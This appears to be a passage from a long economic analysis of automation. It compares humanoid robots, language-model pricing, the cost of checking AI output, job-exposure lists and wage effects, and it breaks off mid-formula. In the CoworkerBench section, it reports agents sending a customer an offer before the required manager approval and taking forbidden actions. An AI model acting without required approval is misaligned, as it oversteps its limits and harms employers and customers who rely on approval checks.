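### Fixed arms and Chinese humanoids

Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and tested Digit several times, but those pilots have ended. Agility told GeekWire that it hopes to work with Amazon again once Digit 5 is ready. 钛媒体 suggests that humanoids offer Amazon little because it has already designed its warehouses around machines that each do one job. The publication estimates that a dedicated sorting machine can be busy for more than 80% of the week, compared with perhaps 15% for a Digit.

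An ordinary industrial arm is much cheaper than Digit for work that stays in one place. Robots in Life gives a price of $25,000 for an arm from the Japanese maker Fanuc. If installation costs twice as much, or $50,000, and running the arm costs $7,000 a year, the total over five years is $110,000. That is about $11 an hour on a single shift, compared with $38 an hour for a purchased Digit. If each move meant paying for installation again, the firm would have to move the arm about six times in five years before Digit became cheaper.

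A humanoid makes more sense where no single task fills the day. It could move totes in the morning, unload pallets in the afternoon and feed a machine at night to reach the 50 or 67 hours it needs. Agility plans all these uses for Digit 5, but its commercial work so far has mostly been moving totes and bins.

Chinese humanoids are far cheaper than Digit. Robots in Life lists Unitree's G1 at $16,000, or about $1.50 an hour over five years of single shifts, before any other costs. It also says the G1 falls over, so the robot is not yet much use to a warehouse that needs heavy totes moved all day. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Black, but many of these robots do little work. Nexithon Technologies cites an HSBC analyst's estimate that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories and a fifth from exhibitions and demonstrations.

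American warehouses may not benefit even if these robots improve, because the US Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list. The ban protects Agility from its cheapest competitors. It also means that a warehouse in Europe or Asia could save money by renting a humanoid, while a warehouse in Georgia with the same wages and number of shifts would still spend less by employing people.

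## Routine office work done by language models

An employer that uses a language model for office work pays only for use, while the model's owner pays for the training and the chips. An office that needs a model for ten minutes a week pays for ten minutes, whereas a warehouse that rents a Digit robot also pays for its idle hours. The employer also has little reason to wait for lower prices, because it owns nothing that will lose value. It usually spends more on the person who checks the model's work than on the model.

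### How providers charge

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model produces, cost more than input tokens, which it receives. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the US company Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reusing text that the model has already processed costs $0.20 per million tokens.

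At those prices, a reply to a customer that uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents. An agent, a model that works through a job in many steps with software tools, costs more because it processes the earlier material again at each step. A job that uses 2 million input tokens, 85% of them reused, and 50,000 output tokens costs $4.74, or $18 without the discount for reuse.

Other models are much cheaper. *WorkFactory* (2026) lists October 2026 prices of $0.07 and $4.80 per million tokens for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same job would cost about 35 cents on that model if it used as many tokens.

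### Why bills rise while prices fall

The price of using a language model with a given level of ability has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the cost of matching earlier models on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and other prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest declines were recent when Epoch AI measured them, so it was unsure they would last.

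*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, but flagship prices showed almost no trend. These declines are slower than those Epoch AI reports because the models in each price range also improved. An employer that always buys the best model gets more ability for its money but not a lower price. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out at twice the price of the company's previous flagship. The latest version costs only a fifth less than the one before.

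Agents also use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots, according to an estimate by Gartner (2026), a research firm. Gartner predicts that by 2030 a very large model will cost providers over 90% less to run than in 2025, but that they will not pass on the whole saving to customers. If the price per token did fall by 90%, a task that took an agent 5 times as many tokens would cost half as much as it did with a chatbot in 2025, and one that took 30 times as many would cost three times as much.

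The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the burden of inference costs will persist, because recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. This raises the cost of each use, whereas training is a fixed cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability still falls quickly. They can both be right, since the newest abilities may stay expensive while routine work, which seldom needs them, gets cheaper.

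### When a model saves money

Suppose a person does a task for H dollars. A model's attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, a person does the task from the beginning. The average cost with the model is a + v + (1 − p)H, which is less than H when

a + v < pH

Suppose a worker costs $40 per task (H), a model's attempt costs $2 (a) and checking the result costs $10 (v). The model then saves money if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. Even a free model would have to succeed more than 25% of the time. Halving the price of the model lowers the required success rate from 30% to 27.5%, while halving the cost of checking lowers it to 17.5%.

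The rule assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time, so the task costs $28 on average. If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $400 to fix, the average rises to $42.40 and the employer would spend less without the model. People make mistakes too, so the comparison should count only the extra errors the model causes.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI researchers, uses the same rule. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the models' work with a person's without being told which was which. In the main comparison of 220 tasks, the expert's work cost an average of $361 per task, and checking a model's version cost an average of $86. The costs below are calculated from those averages and the published cost ratios.

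| Model | Success rate | Cost of one attempt | Total with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | $361 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest model, but it was the only one that cost more to use than it saved. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert before counting the cost of checking its work, and only 1.18 times cheaper after. These models are old, but the work of better ones would still have to be checked. If a model succeeded 80% of the time at $5 an attempt, the total cost per task would fall to about $163, more than half of it for checking.

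Checking also limits the time saved. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every GPT-5 attempt had succeeded, the work would have gone only 3.6 times faster, because the expert took 404 minutes and the checker took 109. OpenAI's announcement of the test had said that models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that figure leaves out the checking.

Two of the assumptions probably make the models look worse than they were. Managers check people's work too, and if that also costs $86, GPT-5 saves $88 a task instead of $54. The test also counted work as a failure if it was merely worse than the expert's. Other experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's failures rated only about 29% unfit for use. An employer willing to accept any usable work would have spent about $150 a task. But roughly 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis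 or an insult to a customer, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the damage these could do.

### How much checking is enough

An employer can save money by checking less, and Lijo, an independent researcher, works out when it should. In his model, each extra minute of checking catches a smaller share of errors than the minute before. A worker should check a draft for

κ × ln(q/q\*) minutes, with q\* = κ/(c − R)

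where q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one, R is the time to fix it, and c is the time lost if nobody finds it. If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, then q\* is 0.85%. When a tenth of drafts contain an error, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each. When one in a hundred does, less than a minute is enough, and below 0.85% the worker should stop checking.

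In this model, a better AI system at first makes the work faster but not more accurate. The worker checks less as the drafts improve, so 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Accuracy improves only when the system is good enough that nobody needs to check its drafts. To be 95% confident that it has reached that point, the employer must check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Trusting a system too early can let errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true error rate. The experiment used a single AI model as reviewer, so people may behave differently.

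Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the main limit on what firms can automate. The cost of automating a task falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, t is the time before an error would be discovered, and S is the checker's experience. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times as much, checking costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this a possible "verification cost disease", like the rising cost of Baumol's string quartet. They also fear a shortage of checkers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that models now take over.

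Their theory fits the early uses of language models, such as chat and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Where work is cheap to automate but expensive to check, they expect firms to use the output unchecked. They have not measured these costs. Their formula also counts the checker's pay for the whole wait, even though the checker can do other work in the meantime. They justify this as the cost of being responsible for an error that nobody has found yet.

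Firms could have a second model check the work. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), which matched classical texts with their translations, found that an agent with an added audit stage cost 5.2 times as much as a single request to a model. That was still cheap, since the agent's own bill was about $2. But models miss many errors. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), ten models tried to correct errors in accounting workpapers. All ten improved the average score, but errors remained and some workpapers got worse. A second model can therefore leave a person fewer errors to find, but it can't yet replace the person where mistakes are expensive.

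### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, whereas many tests of AI use short exercises written for the purpose. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less. They include architecture, video, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human graders compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if at least two graders think a reasonable client would accept its work.

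In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Across all the agents, nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about $7 for each project attempted. A grader needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, and at $50 an hour that time costs $9.50. Checking every project would therefore have cost more than the completed ones were worth, even if Manus had been free.

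By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Manus had succeeded mostly on projects worth about half the average. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, each attempt now saves about $130 of a freelancer's work on average, before subtracting the cost of the model and of checking its work. A client would probably need longer to check than the graders' 11 minutes, because the graders had a finished human version to compare with.

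The index is an imperfect guide to routine office work because much of it is design work that few clerks do, and it leaves out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI lowers the total cost of the projects if the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. That figure can overstate the saving because it assumes the buyer knows in advance which projects the agent will get right.

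### Models and professionals on everyday tasks

Comparisons on more ordinary office tasks show very large savings, though they leave out the time a person needs to review the AI agent's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people charged $24.79 a task on average, while agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents typically finished a workpaper in 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for an auditor.

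Including the cost of checking a model's work can turn a saving into a loss. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, on the 220 *GDPval* tasks. Its work was worth $74.19 a task, counting failures as worthless, and it cost $1.92 a task to run. If checking costs $86 a task, as Patwardhan and colleagues found, an employer would lose about $14 a task. The loss is approximate because the two studies used the same tasks but averaged them differently. A small AI model graded the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

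Zeinali and colleagues then compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI. These experts worked about 23% faster than unaided ones, and the model matched their work half as often. The model's net value fell by 70%, to about $22 a task. Many professionals already use AI, which is a form of partial automation, so H should be the cost of a person working with a model rather than alone.

Spreadsheets are still difficult for models. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional workbooks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts and the median model 19.3%. With H at $40 and checking at $10, a firm would lose money using the median model even if it were free, but would save money using Gemini 4 Argon at any price below $5.32 an attempt. This gives firms a good reason to pay for flagship models when much cheaper ones are available.

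Data entry is a more promising use. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. On a test of computer use, it succeeded on 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for an earlier model. That is slow, but an employer pays no wages while the software works. Part of the checking also costs almost nothing, because a database can reject an impossible date or an unknown account number, though it can't catch a wrong entry that looks plausible. The best model may not be necessary, since Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, found that models differed least on work such as maintaining records.

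Mistakes are harder to catch in time when the work involves other people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated workdays among colleagues played by other models. The tasks were easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, but the agent had to know whose approval it needed and what it could tell a customer. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of runs. Over three runs of each task, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% of tasks but all three times on only 50.0%.

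In one task the agent manages a television schedule. It must get the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser a replacement slot, but in two runs out of three it emailed the offer before the manager had agreed. Checking the email after it is sent is too late, because the advertiser has already read it. An employer can avoid such mistakes by approving messages before they go out, but that makes checking more expensive. Paying for more computation helps only a little. When the agents reasoned for longer, they omitted required actions 30% less often but took forbidden ones only 10% less often.

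People also make mistakes in this work. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent did about as well as the professionals on questions of discretion and better on everything else.

### What employers have found

Some firms replaced customer-service workers early and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision within weeks and apologised, after the staff union said calls were increasing.

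Customer service can look cheaper to automate than it is because customers, not paid staff, check the model's answers. A wrong answer costs the firm money later, when the customer calls again or leaves. Today's models are much better than those of 2024 and 2025, so the two reversals don't show that automating the same jobs would fail now.

A more widespread problem in 2026 has been cost. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in a few months, according to 赵 in *企业AI账单失控*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Another company, which had set no limits, spent $500 million on Anthropic's models in one month. Walmart restricted staff use of AI for making spreadsheets and presentations. By October, the main question in two consultancy reports had shifted from whether AI worked to whether organisations could keep paying for it, according to Capelouto (2026)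 in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn*.

Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that the heaviest business users were spending around $7,500 per employee a month. That is $90,000 a year, about four-fifths of the full cost of an average full-time worker in the US private sector. Uber set a limit of $1,500 per employee a month. To cover that spending, an employee who reaches the limit has to save 15 hours of work a month if the work costs $100 an hour, or 32 hours at the private-sector average of $46.89.

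Some spending on language models replaced no labour. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, which gave staff a reason to use models whether or not it saved money. Both companies later dropped their rankings. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked recording from the consultancy Accenture in which a speaker says that converting PDFs into slides is a big source of token use. Even a cheap model saves nothing if nobody would otherwise have made the slides.

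The consultancy Bain found that some other firms had cut costs by 10% to 20% with AI, though many had increased their AI spending before they saw the full savings. Landymore suggests that AI prices may rise, because providers are selling tokens at a loss to attract customers. That could happen with the leading models, but competition should limit any increase for routine work, since any company with the hardware can run a model such as GLM 5.2. Zeinali and colleagues' figure of $1.92 a task already includes the hardware at published rental rates.

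Language models are still little used in large areas of office work. Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's January 2026 data, in which only 17.2% of the tasks in the O*NET database showed more than minimal use of Claude. Of the tasks on which they estimate models could save workers a lot of time, 79% saw little use. Besides physical work, the main obstacles they identify are privacy rules and companies' own software, which a general chatbot can't access. Connecting a model to that software is another fixed cost that a small firm may never recover.

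## Which jobs come first, and how well lists of exposed jobs predict it

Offices have had language models for about four years, and most earlier machines took longer than that to spread. The table compares the eight cases.

| Machine | Labour it replaces | What decided the timing | From working machine to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Hand spinners | Price of a jenny in days' pay; days spent spinning | About 20 years in England; not by 1790 in France |
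| Tomato harvester | Pickers | Loss of Mexican guest workers; a tougher tomato | 8 years (1960 to 1968) |
| Dial telephone | Operators | Size of the exchange; changes to the rest of the business | About 50 years (1889 to 1940) |
| Industrial robots | Welders, machine loaders, packers | Installation cost; length of production runs; pay | More than 30 years, and still uneven |
| Self-checkout, kiosks, car-wash machines | Cashiers, car washers | Theft; how busy the site is; supply of cheap labour | Self-checkout had 30% of transactions by 2021, then several chains cut back |
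| Computer vision | People who check things by eye | Number of workers who share one system | Not yet |
| Humanoid robots | Warehouse workers | Hours worked a week; speed | Not yet |
| Language models | Clerks, customer-service staff | Cost of checking the work | About 4 years so far, with patchy use |

These times are rough because they depend on the starting date. The tomato harvester took eight years from its first commercial showing but 19 from the start of the project. Dial service took about 50 years from Strowger's invention but about 20 from AT&T's first dial telephones. But in the three oldest cases, the machine worked for years before most potential buyers wanted it.

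### A rule for the order

The same comparison applies to all eight machines. Automating a task pays when

w > M / (u × v) + F / S

Here w is the full cost of an hour of labour, M is the yearly cost of one machine, u is the hours it works in a year, and v is its speed compared with a person's. F is the yearly share of the fixed costs, such as engineering, installation and reorganising the work. S is the hours of labour the system replaces in a year, counting everyone who shares those fixed costs.

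Suppose a machine costs $10 for each hour of labour it replaces, plus $1 million a year in fixed costs. A task that takes 20,000 hours a year at $40 an hour should stay with people, because automating it would cost $60 an hour, including $50 in fixed costs. A task that takes 500,000 hours a year at $20 an hour is worth automating, because the fixed costs add only $2 an hour, for a total of $12. Workers on the second task earn half as much per hour, but employers spend $10 million a year on it, compared with $800,000 on the first.

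Automation should therefore come early for tasks that a machine can do well, that employers spend a lot on in total, and that recur in much the same form, so that many users can share one system. It also helps if the machine stays busy and little else has to change. A serious shortfall on one of these conditions can outweigh the rest. Growers spend heavily on picking strawberries, but in the 1960s there was no machine they could buy. Plumbing is also a large expense for households, but a system that worked in one kitchen might not work in the next.

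Parts of the order in the eight cases look wrong until one knows the details. Small rural telephone companies automated before AT&T did, partly because a new company had no existing operation to reorganise. The rule can explain that, but few people would have predicted it. Since the rule comes from these eight cases, they can't also be used to test it.

### Why the lowest-paid jobs need not go first

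A low wage makes a job less attractive to automate. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, build a model on this point. Tasks range from simple to complex, and skilled workers have the greatest advantage in the complex ones. Employers choose whatever does each task most cheaply, so a machine takes over task x when

1 / (q × ψₖ(x)) < wₛ / ψₛ(x) for every type of worker s

where 1/q is the price of a unit of capital and ψₖ(x) is how much of the task that unit can do. The wage of a worker with skill s is wₛ, and ψₛ(x) is how much of the task that worker can do. Each side is the cost of getting the same amount of work done.

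Here are some invented costs:

| | Simple task | Middling task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest worker | $12 | $30 | $80 |
| Machine at today's price | $15 | $20 | $120 |
| Machine after a 25% price cut | $11.25 | $15 | $90 |

At today's price, the machine does only the middling task. It could also do the simple task, but a person does that for less. Acemoglu and Loebbing call this interior automation because people keep the tasks at both ends of the range.

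That protection would disappear if a minimum wage raised the labour cost of the simple task to $16 or if machine prices fell by 25%, because employers would then switch to the machine. Acemoglu and Loebbing fit their model to US wages since 1980 and estimate that another fall in the cost of capital as large as the one from 1980 to 2016 would hurt the lowest-paid workers more than that one did.

A firm's scale can also affect which tasks it automates. Acemoglu and Loebbing describe a model by Ales and colleagues in which a firm can't buy a fraction of a machine. In that model, small producers automate tasks of medium complexity, while large producers, which can use a machine fully, automate simple tasks.

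### The shrinking middle

US employment has changed roughly as interior automation would predict. Over several decades, it shifted from production and clerical work to better-paid managerial, professional and technical jobs and to lower-paid services, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Similar shifts occurred in other rich countries. *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, 2024) cites official figures showing that between 2001 and 2017 the number of US telephone operators fell by 90%, telemarketers by 61% and travel agents by 45%.

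The economist David Autor explains the decline of middle-paid work differently. Those jobs contained many routine tasks, which were the easiest to program. Acemoglu and Loebbing regard the two explanations as complementary, and the decline fits both. Minimum wages help to distinguish the explanations because they raise the cost of low-paid labour without making the work easier for a machine to do.

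Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, tracked low-paid US occupations as minimum wages rose. Between 1999 and 2009, minimum wage increases led to job losses in occupations with many routine mental tasks. Between 2010 and 2018, those losses grew, and routine manual jobs also began to disappear. The total job loss linked to routine work was twice as large in the second period. The cost explanation predicts this pattern, since minimum wages were rising sharply in many places while the price of information technology fell by more than 20%.

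The same increases were followed by growth in low-paid jobs that involve dealing with people. In the 2010s that growth may no longer have made up for the losses. Black workers fared especially badly, and the kinds of jobs they held explain little of the difference. Aaronson and Phelan, like Lordan and Neumark, observe jobs but not the machines themselves.

### Why office work may go before cleaning or plumbing

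Low pay helps protect cleaners from automation, and so does the difficulty of building machines that can see and move as people do. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the sight and movement of a one-year-old. People call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and underestimate how hard it is. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult.

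Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, explain that a robot working in a home has to recognise irregular objects in a cluttered room, pick them up without crushing them, and notice and recover when it drops one. Warehouses and hospitals are easier for robots because their builders left room for wheeled equipment. The robot maker Kiva made warehouses easier still by putting bar-code stickers on the floor, so that its robots could always determine their location. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions don't vary, but few households would rearrange their homes to suit a cleaning robot.

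Much office work avoids these problems because the documents are already on a computer. One language model can also serve millions of customers, whereas a cleaning robot has to travel to each building and sits idle between jobs. Low pay and the difficulty of automating their work both protect cleaners. Plumbers are better paid, so they are protected mainly by the difficulty.

Recent exposure scores, which measure whether AI could do or speed up a job's tasks, show how much this has changed the order. In one version of the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 38.4% of the highest-paid fifth. In another version, the figures are 4.7% and 34.2%. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares 754 occupations and finds that those more exposed to AI tend to be less dull, dirty and dangerous, even among occupations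 of the same broad type. AI is therefore often least able to do the work that people would most like to hand over to machines.

### How the lists reach 47%, 9% and 19%

The best-known list of jobs at risk is Frey and Osborne's. They began at an Oxford workshop with machine-learning researchers, where they labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

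To score the rest, they chose nine features from the O*NET database that they thought would hold machines back. These include finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and cramped workspaces. A statistical model learned how the features related to the 70 labels, gave each of 702 occupations a score f, and turned it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7. Those occupations employed 47% of US workers. They described the jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" but did not predict that employers would automate them.

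The model was trained on half of the labels and tested on the other half. It ranked a job labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they were correct.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used a survey of individual workers to estimate how Frey and Osborne's scores related to what each person did, then calculated a new score for each worker. Only 9% of US workers scored above 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

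The result changed because most workers in some occupations rated likely to be automated do group work or deal with people face to face. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do neither. Retail salespeople had a 92% chance, and only 4% of them do neither.

Arntz and colleagues are right that jobs with the same title vary a lot, but their estimate that 9% of jobs are at high risk of automation may be too low. Contact with customers doesn't always protect a job. Self-checkout, for example, took over cashiers' work without replacing the conversation. Part of the drop from earlier estimates may also be statistical. When a model explains only some of the differences between jobs, its predictions cluster towards the middle, so fewer of them exceed the 70% cut-off for high risk.

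Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. According to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, the study found that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

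| Study | Unit scored | What the score measures | Cut-off | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupation | Whether equipment could do the whole job | Probability above 70% | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual worker | The same, re-estimated from each worker's tasks | Probability above 70% | 9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Task | Whether a language model could halve the time | At least half of tasks | 19% |
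| Eloundou and colleagues | Task | The same | At least a tenth of tasks | 80% |

The figures measure different things. If a worker's tasks all take equally long and she can do half of them twice as fast, she saves a quarter of her time. Her employer might then need fewer people or give her more work.

### How far the lists agree

Different methods often give the same job very different scores. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* compared several lists made before the recent language models. Even in the pair of AI-focused lists that agreed best, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. Newer measures agree more closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* finds a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model score and an older AI index, so one explains about 69% of the variation in the other.

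Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and co-authors gave the questions from *GPTs are GPTs* to three newer models, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

A list can also go out of date. Frey and Osborne expected jobs that need a lot of creativity to be safe for decades. Thirteen years later, the best AI agents can complete a good share of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which involve design.

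### What predicted automation over twenty years

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, checked predictions against 1,505 reports on the level of automation in 832 types of US job between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two sets of vulnerability scores together explained about 15% of the variation in automation levels. The 25 most useful O*NET job features explained about 55%, and once these were in the model, pay, employment and the scores added little.

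The best single predictor of automation was how much the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Repeating the same tasks and working indoors in a controlled environment were also associated with more automation, while creative thinking and physical closeness to other people were associated with less. The features that predicted automation didn't change over the twenty years. According to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a blog post Hanson updated in May 2025, five more years of data made little difference.

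These results support parts of the ranking rule. Repetition and controlled conditions make a task easier for a machine, and Hanson's post *Automation* says pay and employment on their own predicted automation in the direction simple theory suggests. But a job whose pace depends on a machine is already partly automated, so the best predictor may be a result of automation rather than a cause. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features also probably makes the fit look better than it is.

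Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, suggests that having little else to change matters so much because automating one task makes the next easier to automate. The machine passes on parts or information in a more standard form. He compares this to settlers, who tend to clear land near existing farms. Over the twenty years, jobs became more suitable for automation by about a third of a standard deviation. A list that scores each task separately would miss this effect.

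Sampson tested Frey and Osborne's scores on 397 jobs. The scores explained about 10% of the variation in how automated the jobs were in 2023, while the jobs' level of automation in 2011 explained 46%. On their own, the scores explained none of the change between 2011 and 2023.

The test is a little harsh, because Frey and Osborne's two decades are not over and they were estimating what was possible. The measure is also weak. Workers rated how automated their own jobs were on a five-point scale, and 61% of the jobs appeared to become less automated. Perhaps people stop thinking of a word processor as automation once everyone has one. The ratings also leave out workers whose jobs disappeared completely.

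### Exposure scores and employment since 2023

Researchers can now compare AI exposure scores with what has happened to jobs since language models came into use. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. Three language models rated what AI could do at four stages, from the years before chatbots to today's agents. In a November 2026 revision, the researchers compared the rise in each occupation's exposure with US employment from early 2023 to mid-2026.

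Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose a significant number of workers overall. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. Most of the decline was among those without a degree. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers probably hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs.

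Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. They found no such pattern for 2017 to 2022, which supports AI as a cause, but remote work may explain part of the decline. When they adjusted for both the level of remote work and changes in it, the estimate fell by up to half. They also cite Nordic studies that found little effect on young workers.

Other results have proved fragile. Lund and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same paper, which found that highly exposed occupations lost employment overall. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) finds a similar loss after 2022, but not when it leaves out 2020 and 2021. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in those years as work moved online, so a return to normal could look like job losses from AI.

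Combining lists may improve predictions. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and co-authors, who found that no single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation. The combination helps identify occupations with high unemployment, but it doesn't show that machines are the cause.

### What exposure scores leave out

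Most of these lists leave out cost. Arntz and colleagues point out that Frey and Osborne asked only whether a machine could do the work, whereas Autor and his co-authors had made the choice to automate depend on the price of the machine relative to the worker. Cost can greatly reduce the amount of work worth automating. The MIT estimates were that a firm building its own systems would gain by automating only 23% or 11%, depending on the estimate, of the visual work that software could do.

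Suppose two employers have clerks who do the same work and so have the same exposure score. A language model could save each clerk 1,200 hours a year, and connecting it to the employer's software costs $200,000 a year. For a dental practice with three clerks, the connection would cost $56 per hour saved, more than the $54 that an average hour of full-time work costs, and the practice would also have to pay for the model and for checking its work. For an insurer with 2,000 clerks, the connection would cost 8 cents per hour saved. The practice would do better to wait until it can buy a ready-made product whose development cost it shares with other practices.

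Dominski and colleagues found that technical occupations contributed little to the fall in young workers and customer service contributed much more, even though AI's abilities advanced most in technical occupations. Cost may also help explain this. Large call centres employ many people to answer similar questions, and they already work through computers, so an employer can spread the fixed costs of automation over a lot of work and has little else to change. Growing demand for software could also have protected the technical jobs.

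Researchers can easily add pay and employment to a list of exposed jobs, but adding the cost of fitting a machine into a workplace is much harder because, as Aaronson and Phelan note, no nationally representative data exist on what US firms spend on automation.

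## What automation does to the wages it depends on

A firm choosing between a machine and a worker can take the wage as given, because its decision alone is too small to change it. When thousands of firms buy the same machine, wages may change. Higher wages would make machines worth buying in more jobs, while lower wages would keep workers cheaper than machines for longer. The simple account, in which wages rise and machine costs fall until they meet, assumes that automation itself won't stop wages from rising.

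### How machines can raise wages

In Zeira's growth model, machines raise wages in the jobs they haven't taken over, because the economy needs both the work machines do and the work people do. If a machine takes over brickmaking, builders put up more houses, and glaziers and electricians earn more. Machines that could do these workers' jobs but were too expensive then become worth buying, and wages rise again in the jobs that remain.

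The process continues indefinitely only if

a > b(1 + ρ)

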